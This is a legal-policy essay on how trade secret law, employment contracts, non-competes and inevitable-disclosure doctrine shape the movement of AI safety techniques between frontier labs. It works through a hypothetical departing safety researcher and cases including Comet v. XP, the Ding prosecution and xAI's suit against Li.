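# Trade secrets, employment contracts and the movement of AI safety techniques between labs

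## How safety techniques travel between labs

An AI safety technique is a method for making an AI system behave as intended, or for testing, monitoring or limiting it. Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models and compete for customers and staff. They develop many safety techniques because they have the models, the computing power and the records of how people misuse their products. A technique developed at one lab may be useful to the others, and to the university groups and nonprofits that study AI risks, but trade secret and employment law give the lab several ways to keep it private.

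Chip and drug makers have relied on trade secret law for decades, and the public often loses little when a rival has to work something out again. With safety techniques the public could lose more, because a dangerous model from a lab that lacked the technique could harm people other than that lab's customers. It therefore matters how much the law blocks the spread of these techniques, and how much stays inside a company for other reasons. The law's effect varies by place. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where the rules are unusually favorable to departing employees, while Google DeepMind is based in London.

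### What a technique consists of

A safety classifier is a second, smaller model that reads what users type and what the main model answers, and blocks exchanges about topics such as growing a pathogen. The idea is easy to explain, but building a classifier requires much more detailed knowledge. A team has to decide how to write the training examples, how many harmless biology questions to mix in with the harmful ones, how high to set the score at which the filter blocks, and what to adjust when the main model changes. It also needs the code that runs the filter inside a product, and the data, which may include real attempts to get around the filter. The team also learns from its failures. For example, it might spend four months on a version that blocks too many biology students, and learn not to try that approach again. Lawyers call this knowledge of what did not work "negative know-how".

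A paper conveys the idea behind a technique well, but only some of the practical detail needed to reproduce it. Authors have limited space, reviewers like clean results, and few people write up failed attempts. Some details are missing because the authors never noticed them. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, meaning what a skilled person can do but cannot fully put into words. In the classic study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories in the early 1970s that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. He found none that got one working from written sources alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

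Machine learning methods are easier to pass on than laser-building skills, because code records much of what laser builders knew only from practice. Even so, a method can work less well outside the lab that developed it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) reports that it left out one group of tests on Claude, Anthropic's model, because the two companies structure a developer's instructions to the model differently. Another set consisted of conversations that human testers had developed against particular models, so replaying them word for word on Claude did not give a fair comparison. In one test of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), Claude matched an OpenAI model only after staff allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes.

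OpenAI found the tests mostly straightforward to run. Interpreting the scores was harder, which the company attributed partly to knowing its own models deeply in a way it could not know Claude. Someone who had only read about the tests would have had a harder time than these testers, who had built them and had the other lab's cooperation.

### Publication

Publication is the easiest route and reaches the most people. Anthropic has also used it to argue for its own existence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the theory that led to the company's founding. He hoped for a "Race to the Top", in which technical safety innovations, "once published, could be adopted by other companies", while good practices would attract talent and push rivals to match them.

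The evidence he gives concerns the second half of the claim. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. This is a plausible account of how a policy spreads through competition for staff, but it doesn't show that a rival has read a paper and got the technique to work. The claim about techniques also applies only if the lab publishes.

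Google DeepMind is the best-documented case of a lab publishing less. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the new rules made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in a product or reveal a commercially valuable technique. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, citing the same Financial Times report, adds that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models did worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

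The rules don't single out safety papers, but they reportedly made it hardest to publish studies of how a deployed model fails, which are often safety studies even if they aren't labelled that way. The embargo delays a paper by six months, and a rival may release a new model in that time without the benefit of the findings. DeepMind's leadership has been open about the motive. Speaking of AI research in general, Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure meant companies could no longer share some things so openly, which he called "a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable".

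Accounts of how much safety work OpenAI publishes conflict. Calvin French-Owen, who spent just over a year there (Willison, *Reflections on OpenAI*, 2025), wrote after leaving that a large number of people at the company worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with bioweapons, and that most of this work went unpublished. A researcher then at OpenAI replied in an online discussion that the company published most of its research on existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad), and that the unpublished work was mostly on practical risks. The researcher had never met resistance to publishing a paper. Another person had, on several projects at OpenAI, and the researcher then conceded that the company had probably blocked some papers. A former policy researcher said that the approval process had grown more laborious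 over the years, and that it was especially hard to publish a problem without a solution.

These are informal remarks from a handful of people, and nobody outside OpenAI can check them against a list of what it has and hasn't released. But French-Owen and the researcher who answered him agree that the practical work tends to stay inside the company. That work relies heavily on settings, data and code, and it may well matter more to the movement of techniques between labs than a few missing papers on existential risk.

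Anthropic's staff describe a freer publication policy. One prominent researcher there said in late 2023 that the policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt the company commercially, although not all of it was published. Another said in 2025 that researchers were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Both spoke anonymously about their own employer, so their accounts warrant some caution.

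Labs probably have mundane reasons for much of what they don't publish. Writing a paper takes weeks that could go into the next model, and many results are too minor to justify the effort. The researcher who defended OpenAI's record also thought that the company rewards people more for putting protections into products than for writing about them. Some work would be dangerous to publish, such as a collection of jailbreaks that still work, which attackers could use.

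Labs also have self-interested reasons not to share safety techniques. A lab that has found out how to stop its coding model from cheating on tests has a better product and a reason to keep the method secret. Some safety work makes models more capable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings, helped turn language models into usable chatbots. A company's lawyers may also worry that frank figures on failures will later be used against it.

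Outsiders can seldom tell why a lab hasn't published a safety technique, since all they can see is that there is no paper. The remedy depends on the reason. A legal exception for safety research would help a good deal if a researcher wants to talk but fears a lawsuit, but it wouldn't help a team that has no time to write.

Amodei's claim looks strongest where the technique consists mostly of the idea and the lab adopting it has plenty of skilled people. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make a related point about capabilities. They argue that computing power alone does not produce a powerful model, because training at that scale is a hard engineering problem, and the biggest developers employ many of the people who can solve it. By the same reasoning, a rival lab that reads a good safety paper can probably work out the missing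 details after some months and some repeated mistakes, while a nonprofit with six staff may never manage it.

### People changing jobs

A researcher who changes employers takes along much of what the paper left out, such as roughly where to set the threshold, which approach wastes four months, and how to tell from a new lab's results what has gone wrong. Safety researchers do move between labs. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, complaining as he left that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety, as Fortune (2025) reported.

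The best recent figures on how often people move come from Zeki Data, a British data company, which shared them with Fortune in August 2026. In 2025, Meta hired 3 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Over the preceding twelve months, 25% of the people who left DeepMind joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI, so about three in five went straight to one of these three direct competitors.

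Zeki's analysis covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It draws on public information compiled that month, so it misses anyone who keeps a low profile online and may undercount the total. It leaves out managers and executives, some of whom will know more than anyone about which projects failed. The shares are published without the number of leavers they are based on. The largest gap for this report is that the figures do not separate out safety staff. Nolan's breakdown of DeepMind by specialism includes language models, computer vision and robotics, but not safety. The data therefore can't show whether safety researchers move more than their colleagues, perhaps for reasons like Leike's, or less. A change of job also doesn't prove that any knowledge was passed on, since a careful person may say nothing about her old work for years.

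People inside the labs seem to think that a lot of research spreads between them. When Albergotti asked staff at top labs how secrecy affects progress, they tended to answer that it doesn't, because talent moves so quickly between companies that "the research might as well be published". A former member of OpenAI's technical staff has said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, which would mostly help labs whose employees live near one another. Hassabis, however, counts the pullback in open research among the things now slowing the field, though he didn't quantify the effect.

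If the staff are right, unpublished safety work is a smaller problem than it looks, and the rules on what departing employees may take with them matter a great deal, because the knowledge spreads when people change jobs. If Hassabis is right, people changing jobs do not make up for missing papers. The two views may differ less than they seem to, since the staff were talking about movement among top labs, where the jobs are, and very little of that movement is to universities.

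The routes also affect one another. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, points out that DeepMind's losses coincided with its tighter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive to people who care about research. The timing is weak evidence, and current and former staff who spoke to Nolan attributed the recent departures to rivals' cash offers, falling morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. It is still possible that when a lab stops its researchers from publishing a technique, some of them leave and take it to a competitor.

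### Agreements between organisations

Labs can also agree to share information. The main standing arrangement belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information in confidence. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the scope as deliberately narrow. The information must concern a vulnerability in frontier models (such as a jailbreak), a threat (such as an attempt to break into one), or a capability that could cause large-scale harm. The recipient may use it only for listed purposes, including safeguards, evaluations and safety research.

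Most of this information is about dangers, so a lab learns what to defend against but has to build the defence itself. But Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* also lists "enhanced safety protocols" among the things members have exchanged, along with security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The forum reports that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it doesn't describe any of them, so outsiders have to take that on trust.

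The Frontier Model Forum warns that such information exchanges quickly lose value once participants fear that what they share will lead to a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss, and that uncertainty about what the law allows them to share adds to the problem. The forum wants to bring in other frontier companies and is exploring exchanges with governments, but the agreement does not currently include universities or nonprofits.

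Two labs can also make their own arrangement, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for their joint testing in 2025. Each relaxed some of its models' safeguards so that the other could run its tests, and both published their findings. Although the findings spread widely, the know-how behind the tests mostly stayed with the teams that built them.

### A researcher leaves Lab A

The legal rules are easier to follow with one case in view. Suppose a researcher has spent three years on safety at a frontier lab, Lab A, working mainly on a classifier like the one described above. She resigns. On her last day she knows, or has access to, six things:

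1. A published method. Lab A's paper explains how to train the classifier, and anyone can read it.
2. The unpublished settings that make the method work, such as the mix of training examples and the threshold for blocking.
3. Which approaches failed, including the one that cost the team four months.
4. The code and training data for the classifier, which sit on Lab A's servers.
5. An idea for a better monitoring method, which came to her at work and which she has never written down or mentioned to anyone.
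6. A weakness in the safeguards Lab A has deployed: a kind of prompt that still gets through.

She would have to copy the code and data to take them with her, but she will remember the rest, including the failed approaches, whether or not she wants to. The weakness is harder to handle, because publishing it would help attackers before it helped anyone else, yet other labs' classifiers may have it too. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers this kind of information, but it operates between companies, so she can't use it herself once she has resigned.

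She has offers from a rival lab, a university and a nonprofit that tests companies' models for dangerous behaviour. The rival could start using everything on the list within weeks and would gain on Lab A as a result. The university would expect her to publish, which would reveal the settings and the failures to every lab and permanently end any secrecy in them. The nonprofit does not compete with Lab A, but it might one day test Lab A's model, and her knowledge of the weakness would then be more valuable than everything else on the list.

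Four legal restrictions affect her choice. Trade secret law forbids her to breach a duty of confidence by disclosing or using information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that Lab A has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. An invention assignment clause in her employment contract gives Lab A the rights to what she invents as its employee. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) requires her to keep specified information confidential, which may include information that is not a trade secret. A non-compete, where the law allows one, bars her from working for a competitor for a period after she leaves. Fortune reported that this period has been six to twelve months for some researchers at Google DeepMind.

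## When a safety technique is a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) is the US federal civil law on trade secrets. It covers scientific, technical and business information of almost any kind, provided the information meets three conditions:

1. Secrecy. People who could profit from the information don't generally know it, and couldn't readily find it out by lawful means.
2. Independent economic value. The information is worth something, or might be, because those people don't have it.
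3. Reasonable measures. The owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

There is no register of trade secrets, so often nobody knows for certain whether something qualifies until a court has ruled.

Thousands of employees can know a secret, as long as they all owe the company a duty of confidence. But information fails the first condition if a competent outsider could readily have worked it out, even if none did. This rule decided *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), a case in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Three senior engineers had left Comet, which makes components for chip-making equipment, and taken thousands of confidential files to XP, a competitor. A jury awarded Comet $40 million, but the appeals court threw out the award because the trial judge had told the jury that XP had to prove the information was readily ascertainable.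 Under the DTSA, Comet had to prove that it wasn't. The court also treated secrecy and value as separate conditions, since information can have either without the other.

Reasonable measures are usually the easiest condition for a frontier lab to meet. Courts look for steps such as NDAs and limits on access, and labs use both.

### State and European law

Nearly every US state has adopted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act (UTSA), a model statute whose definition of a trade secret the DTSA largely follows. The federal law does not replace state law, so Lab A could sue under both.

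Under California law, by contrast, the defendant has to prove that the information was readily ascertainable by lawful means and, as the Ninth Circuit explains, must actually have obtained it by those means. Suppose anyone could estimate the classifier's blocking threshold by sending a few thousand test prompts to Lab A's product. The threshold would probably not be a secret under the DTSA, but it might still be one under California law if the researcher simply remembered it and nobody had run the test.

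In the European Union, Directive 2016/943 sets similar conditions: the information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be the subject of reasonable steps to protect it. The UK wrote this definition into its own regulations in 2018 and has kept it since leaving the EU. Under the directive's preamble, information can have commercial value if a leak would harm the holder's "scientific and technical potential". An unprofitable safety method could qualify more easily under that wording than under the American definition. But European law does not treat trade secrets as exclusive property, as *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) explains, and the directive contains exceptions for whistleblowing and other legitimate interests.

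### Misappropriation

A company can sue over a trade secret only if someone misappropriates it, so it has no monopoly on the information. Misappropriation means acquiring the secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it in breach of a duty of confidence. Improper means include theft, bribery and persuading someone to break a promise of secrecy. A new employer can also be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that information from a recruit came from a breach of confidence.

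Trade secret law allows independent discovery and reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it). A patent owner can stop an independent inventor from using the invention, but has to publish it and loses the right after about twenty years. A trade secret owner publishes nothing and may keep the secret indefinitely. If trade secret owners could also stop independent inventors, they would have stronger protection than patent owners without giving the public anything in return.

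Frontier labs work on much the same problems, so two of them will sometimes develop the same safety technique independently, and each may then use it. Independent development is harder to show when one lab has just hired from the other. XP's new engineers delivered complete designs and a development plan in nine days, which is hard to explain as fresh work. A lab that did develop a method by itself will want dated records of its experiments.

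Reverse engineering is harder with AI than with hardware, because a customer sees the model's answers and never its internals. The law professor Camilla Hrdy has written an article on how a company can sell such a product and still keep the technology secret, and she answers questions about it in Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025). One question was whether someone who uses ChatGPT to find another party's trade secrets could be liable for misappropriation, and she answered "potentially". The law firm Beck Reed Riden's post *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* says that a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and secret training methods fit comfortably within the definition of a trade secret, but that answers obtained through a public interface are the harder case.

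### Does a safety technique have economic value?

The argument that safety techniques qualify can be set out in four premises:

Premise 1: A safety technique is technical information, which the statute covers.

Premise 2: Its unpublished details are not generally known or readily ascertainable.

Premise 3: The lab takes reasonable measures to keep those details secret.

Premise 4: The details have economic value because rivals don't have them.

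Conclusion: The unpublished details are a trade secret.

The first premise holds, and the third usually does. The second depends on how much an outsider could learn from papers and from testing the product. The fourth is the hardest to establish, because some safety techniques lower the risk of a catastrophe without attracting customers.

In 1986 the Ninth Circuit considered a claim by the Church of Scientology that a breakaway group was using its stolen scriptures. The church relied on the spiritual advantage that the texts gave its followers, and the court held that this was not the kind of value a trade secret needs. A federal judge in California later accepted that Scientology texts could qualify, on evidence that they brought in a good deal of money. By analogy, a lab would have to show that a safety technique has a commercial benefit, not just that it makes humanity safer.

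A safety technique can often have economic value indirectly. A rival that learns the technique saves the cost of developing it. A lab may also be unable to release a profitable model until its safeguards work, and a better safeguard may block fewer legitimate customers. The statute counts potential value, so the technique needn't have earned anything yet.

But the value has to come from secrecy, and a useful technique may be worth as much to its owner after everyone else has it. A lab that wants competitors to adopt its safety methods, as Amodei says Anthropic does, may lose little when they do. A defendant's lawyer could quote such statements in court. The lab could answer that it meant only the methods it chose to publish, not the ones it kept secret.

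How much this matters depends on how strictly judges apply the condition. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) describes a common line of reasoning under which almost any secret meets it. Secrecy costs money and companies don't spend money for nothing, the reasoning goes, so whatever a company keeps secret must have value. Hrdy argues that courts should not presume value from secrecy, and should count only value in market competition, not the benefit of hiding something embarrassing.

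Three examples show where her stricter test would make a difference.

A jailbreak classifier passes either test. Its settings determine how many dangerous requests it lets through and how many legitimate questions from biology students it blocks, and a rival that learned those settings could use them immediately.

An interpretability method, which examines a model's internal workings to explain its behavior, is a more doubtful trade secret. Suppose Lab A has a way of detecting that a model is hiding its intentions, but the method is slow and no product uses it. Lab A could point to the research time a rival would save, or to the chance that the method will one day help fix commercial models. A lenient court would probably accept that. Under Hrdy's test, Lab A would need evidence that the method gives it a competitive advantage, and it might not have any.

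An evaluation suite, a set of tests for dangerous behavior, does depend on secrecy, because a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass them. For a company that sells testing, that secrecy plainly has economic value. For a lab that tests only its own models, secrecy mainly keeps the warnings accurate, although a rival that obtained the tests would still save the cost of writing them. A lab's claim to secrecy might be weaker for its embarrassing scores than for its test methods. In a discrimination suit against Microsoft, a judge found the company's secrecy claim "very persuasive" for its diversity strategies but "less persuasive" for the raw figures on its workforce.

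Buccafusco and his co-authors doubt that competitive value can be reliably separated from reputational value, since the same information can have both and companies can nearly always describe a competitive use for it. I think they are right about technical information. Most unpublished safety techniques will probably qualify as trade secrets, and the public's interest in seeing them spread is not part of the definition.

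### Combinations and failures

A trade secret can consist entirely of public parts. The EU directive, following the world trade treaty on intellectual property, protects information whose "precise configuration and assembly" is not generally known, and US courts reach the same result. Lab A might train its classifier on three public datasets, using an open-source model and a published method. Anyone can get these, but the proportions of the datasets that work may still be secret.

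The combination has to be more than what any skilled engineer would have put together. In the Comet case, XP's expert testified that competitors' patents and products already disclosed significant parts of the claimed secrets, and that "everyone knew" one component was needed. Comet replied that patents don't reveal the strategy behind design choices. The Ninth Circuit left that dispute to a new jury. A lab suing over a classifier would face the same argument about every ingredient described in its published papers.

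Negative know-how can also qualify. Hrdy lists it among the things that can have economic value, and the official commentary to the UTSA gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will fail. A rival that avoids Lab A's four-month mistake saves four months of a team's salaries and computing power.

Such a claim is hard to enforce because the researcher uses the knowledge by avoiding an approach that failed. Lab A would have to show that its rival avoided the approach because of her, and not because the rival's own staff thought it looked unpromising. Even then, a judge could hardly order the rival to try the failed approach. The claim is easier to prove if she hands over a written record of the failed experiments.

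### Claiming too much

A company doesn't have to identify its secrets until it sues. The law professor John Villasenor argues that the statutes don't even require an owner to know what its secret is, and Mondaq's *Who Owns an AI-Generated Trade Secret* agrees. This matters for AI because a trained model may contain useful information that nobody at the company understands. In court, however, the owner has to describe the secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge. Foley Hoag's *Litigating Trade Secret Claims Focused on Generative AI* reports that judges increasingly demand this of AI companies early in a case.

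Comet began with twenty alleged secrets, took five to trial and persuaded the jury that XP had misappropriated three. A researcher deciding what she may say at a new job has no such findings to consult, only a contract that probably describes the lab's confidential information very broadly. Kilic argues that the law already overprotects AI companies' code, algorithms and training data, and that vague limits make trade secret claims easy to assert and hard to dispute. A lab's claim over a safety technique may keep a researcher from discussing it for years, even if the claim would fail in court.

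### What a court can order

Under the DTSA, a court can order a defendant to stop using the secret and to pay the owner for its losses and for the defendant's unjust gains. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount on top, plus legal fees. The first Comet judgment awarded $20 million in compensation, another $20 million as punishment, over $17 million in fees and a permanent injunction. The appeals court threw out the whole judgment and ordered a new trial.

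XP had not released any product using the secrets when the case came to trial. Comet based its claim on the research and development costs that XP had avoided. A lab could use the same method to value a safety technique that has never earned revenue.

An injunction against using a safety technique could leave a rival's model less safe. Under the DTSA, a court can, in exceptional circumstances, let the defendant keep using the technique in return for a reasonable royalty. The commentary to the UTSA, which has a similar provision, cites a 1967 New York case about an aircraft weapons control system. The judge declined to stop the supplier because doing so would have endangered American forces in Vietnam. A lab could make a comparable argument about a safeguard against biological weapons, but it would be asking for an exception and would still have to pay the royalty.

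Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison for each count. Prosecutors must show, among other things, that the defendant meant someone other than the owner to benefit economically. Economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or its agents, carries up to fifteen years. England has no general crime of stealing trade secrets, though since 2023 it has been an offence to obtain or disclose one for a foreign power.

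The best-known prosecution over AI trade secrets is against Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, he copied text from internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. During the same period, he founded an AI company in Shanghai. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The documents concerned the chips and software in Google's supercomputers, not safety.

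Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to keep the files secret. According to the defence case reported in Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, and the company's confidentiality labels were incoherent. His lawyers also said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. In January 2026 the jury still convicted him on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. It found 97 of the 112 alleged secrets unproved, according to the defence motion described in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial in US trade secret case* (2026).

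In August, the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions for lack of evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the theft convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On September 1, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing.

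The sentence was far below the maximum, but the case is still a warning to anyone thinking of keeping a copy of their work. Proving fifteen of the 112 secrets was enough to convict, and the prosecution did not need a finished product. The case is much less relevant to a researcher who leaves with only her memory.

### Can protection increase sharing?

Trade secret law may hinder the spread of safety techniques, but the law professor Mark Lemley argued in 2008 that it can also help information spread. He reasoned that companies rely less on walls, locks and small circles of trusted staff when they can sue someone who betrays them.

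Trade secret law also eases a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified. A buyer can't judge what information is worth without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. If the law punishes misuse, the owner can show the information first and negotiate afterwards. Lab A could let a university team examine its classifier's settings because it would have a remedy if the team passed them to a rival. Google's files fit the first part of Lemley's argument rather well, because the company left many of them open to 160,000 people and Ding could still be prosecuted.

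One objection is that this kind of sharing comes with a duty of confidentiality, so the university team could study the settings but not publish them, and other labs would learn nothing. Buccafusco and colleagues add that outsiders often need to examine a secret to find out whether it involves something harmful, and that disclosure wide enough for that purpose can destroy its legal protection. Their example is the painkiller Vioxx. Its maker had given regulators data pointing to heart risks years before the danger became public, but secrecy kept independent researchers from seeing it.

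The law also gives a lab no reason to share with a competitor it wants to beat. Lemley's argument is persuasive for exchanges between organisations that already want to cooperate, and for letting outside testers in, but it offers little to a six-person nonprofit that no lab has invited in.

### The six items from Lab A

The researcher's six items have the same status whether she joins the rival, the university or the nonprofit. Telling a nonprofit is still disclosure, and good motives are not a general defence to a civil claim. But the law gives immunity for certain confidential reports to officials and lawyers.

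1. The published method is not a trade secret. She can use it anywhere.
2. The unpublished settings very probably are, unless outsiders could readily work them out by testing the product. They save a rival time and money, and Lab A protects them.
3. The failed approaches probably qualify too, at least in detail. Lab A would find it hard to prove that she had used them. Some of what she learned from them will also have become part of her general skill and knowledge, which she may take to any employer.
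4. The code and training data are the clearest case. Copying them without permission could be misappropriation even if she never opened the files again, and it could expose her to prosecution. Public datasets within the collection stay public, but Lab A's selection from them may be secret.
5. The unwritten monitoring idea could qualify, since the information needn't be on paper and, on Villasenor's view, Lab A needn't know about it. But Lab A can't describe to a judge an idea it has never heard of, and its claim depends on whether her contract makes the idea its property in the first place.
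6. The weakness in the safeguards is the least certain. A rival could use it to repair its own classifier, which gives it some competitive value, but much of Lab A's interest in silence is about attackers and embarrassment. If an outside tester could find the same prompt in an afternoon, it is probably not a secret under the DTSA. Her NDA may forbid her to mention it anyway.

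## What a researcher may carry in her head

A researcher who leaves Lab A may use the general skill and knowledge she gained there for any later employer, even if she knew nothing about classifiers when she arrived and Lab A paid for everything she learned. Otherwise someone who learned a trade at one company could never practice it at another. But after three years on one classifier, her skill and Lab A's secrets are hard to tell apart, because she picked up both from the same experiments and meetings.

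### Separating skill from secrets

No statute sets an exact boundary, so judges decide case by case. Much depends on how specific the information is. In *Winston Research Corp. v. Minnesota Mining & Manufacturing Co.* (1965), engineers left a 3M division that made a very precise tape recorder and built a comparable machine for a new company within about fourteen months. The Ninth Circuit let them keep using the general approach, which followed from well-known engineering principles, but upheld a two-year ban on using the detailed specifications of the parts. Two years was roughly the head start 3M would have had over an honest competitor.

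By that standard, the researcher may tell a new employer that a classifier needs plenty of harmless biology questions in its training data, but she may not pass on the exact proportion Lab A chose after dozens of experiments.

Judges also consider what other people in the field know. If competent engineers at other labs already know something, it isn't a secret. Hrdy argued in a 2019 article, *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox*, that the general skill a worker is free to use must also include some expertise that outsiders lack, since a separate rule for general skill would otherwise add nothing. This matters a great deal at a frontier lab because few people have built safeguards for the largest models, so most engineers would not know much of what the researcher has learned. If a judge considered only what her peers know, she could take very little with her.

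In most of the United States, an employee who leaves without taking any documents can still misuse trade secrets she remembers. Many engineers believe they may use whatever they can remember. In 2008 the Ohio Supreme Court considered the case of a pension analyst who had set up his own firm and used a memorized client list to win fifteen of his old employer's clients. The court held that a memorized list could be a trade secret just as a written one could.

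In practice, a researcher who leaves with only her memory is much harder to sue than one who copied files, even if some of what she remembers is secret. Copied files are evidence that someone meant to take something, and they preserve exact numbers that most people forget within months.

English law gives former employees somewhat more freedom to use what they know. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), a sales manager had left to start a rival business. The Court of Appeal held that employees must keep ordinary confidential information private while employed, but that after they leave, their implied duty of confidence covers only trade secrets and information of similar sensitivity. The EU directive on trade secrets likewise gives no ground for limiting workers' use of "experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their employment". A researcher who leaves Google DeepMind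 in London could therefore use much of what she remembers, unless her contract restricts her.

### Inevitable disclosure

Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, a court may restrict a former employee's new job before she has revealed anything, on the grounds that she would inevitably use her old employer's secrets in it.

The best-known example is *PepsiCo v. Redmond*, which the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit decided in 1995. William Redmond had run PepsiCo's business in California and accepted a senior job at Quaker Oats, which sold Gatorade and Snapple. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. Without relying on stolen documents, PepsiCo argued that he knew its pricing, marketing and distribution plans for the coming year and would rely on them whenever he made a decision about Quaker's drinks.

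The court agreed. It thought Redmond would need "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information" to avoid using the plans, and it upheld an order that kept him out of the job for about six months. The judges also gave weight to a finding that he had not been honest with PepsiCo about his intention to leave.

Six months was a reasonable period because annual sales plans go out of date. Engineering knowledge can stay useful for longer. The argument would also apply uncomfortably well to a safety researcher. Lab A could say that she can't set a threshold for a rival's classifier without thinking of the one she knows from Lab A, and it would not have to show that she had disclosed anything.

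California's courts reject the doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Co.* (2002), a sales executive who handled a lock maker's account with Home Depot moved to a direct competitor. The state appeals court would not infer from his new job that he would misuse secrets. It reasoned that the doctrine would in effect impose a non-compete, which California does not allow, after the fact and without the employee's agreement. I find this argument persuasive. Redmond's employer could have asked him to sign a non-compete but didn't, and it still got much of the benefit of one.

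A federal court may not use the Defend Trade Secrets Act to stop someone from taking a job. The court may attach conditions to the job, but only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". State law still applies alongside the Act, so an employer in a state that accepts inevitable disclosure can still rely on that doctrine.

Klasa and colleagues, in a 2018 study of corporate debt, counted 21 states whose courts had adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine, three of which later rejected it. Because courts adopted it in different years, researchers can compare states where the law changed with states where it stayed the same. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay did this in *Trade Secrets and Innovation* (2018). They followed individual inventors' patents before and after their state adopted the doctrine, and found that patenting suffered after adoption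 compared with that of unaffected inventors elsewhere in the country.

The results fitted best with the explanation that inventors who can't easily leave have less reason to do work that impresses outside employers. The data did not support the more obvious explanation, that people moved less and so combined fewer ideas from different companies. Some of the fall in patenting came from companies choosing secrecy over patents, so patent records overstate the loss of invention.

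Labs seldom patent safety techniques, so these findings apply only by analogy. But if the explanation is right, the doctrine could reduce publication as well as movement, because a paper is one of the main ways a safety researcher impresses other employers.

### xAI sues Li and then OpenAI

The fullest test so far of these rules between AI labs involves xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok models. In the summer of 2025, eight of its engineers and executives left in quick succession, nearly all of them for OpenAI. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) sets out what xAI alleged about them:

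- Xuechen Li, a senior engineer, uploaded xAI's entire source code base to a personal cloud account.
- Jimmy Fraiture, another engineer, copied files to a personal device, including a recording of a meeting at which Musk discussed the company's plans.
- A finance executive knew xAI's secrets about data centers and took a job at OpenAI.
- Two people kept work chats on their own devices and later shared them with an unidentified third party.
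- One tried, after starting at OpenAI, to open an xAI document about data centers, and failed.
- Two simply left.

xAI sued Li in August 2025, alleging that he had admitted to stealing trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Li denies wrongdoing. Early in the case, the court issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that holds matters still while a case gets going. It barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he had deleted its confidential information. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer.

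California's rejection of inevitable disclosure did not save Li's job, because xAI had evidence that he had copied files and did not have to rely on what he knew. The order was meant to be temporary, but it cost him the position. Belanger (2026) reports in *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* that he also became the subject of an FBI investigation. Anything he said to defend himself against xAI could therefore help prosecutors.

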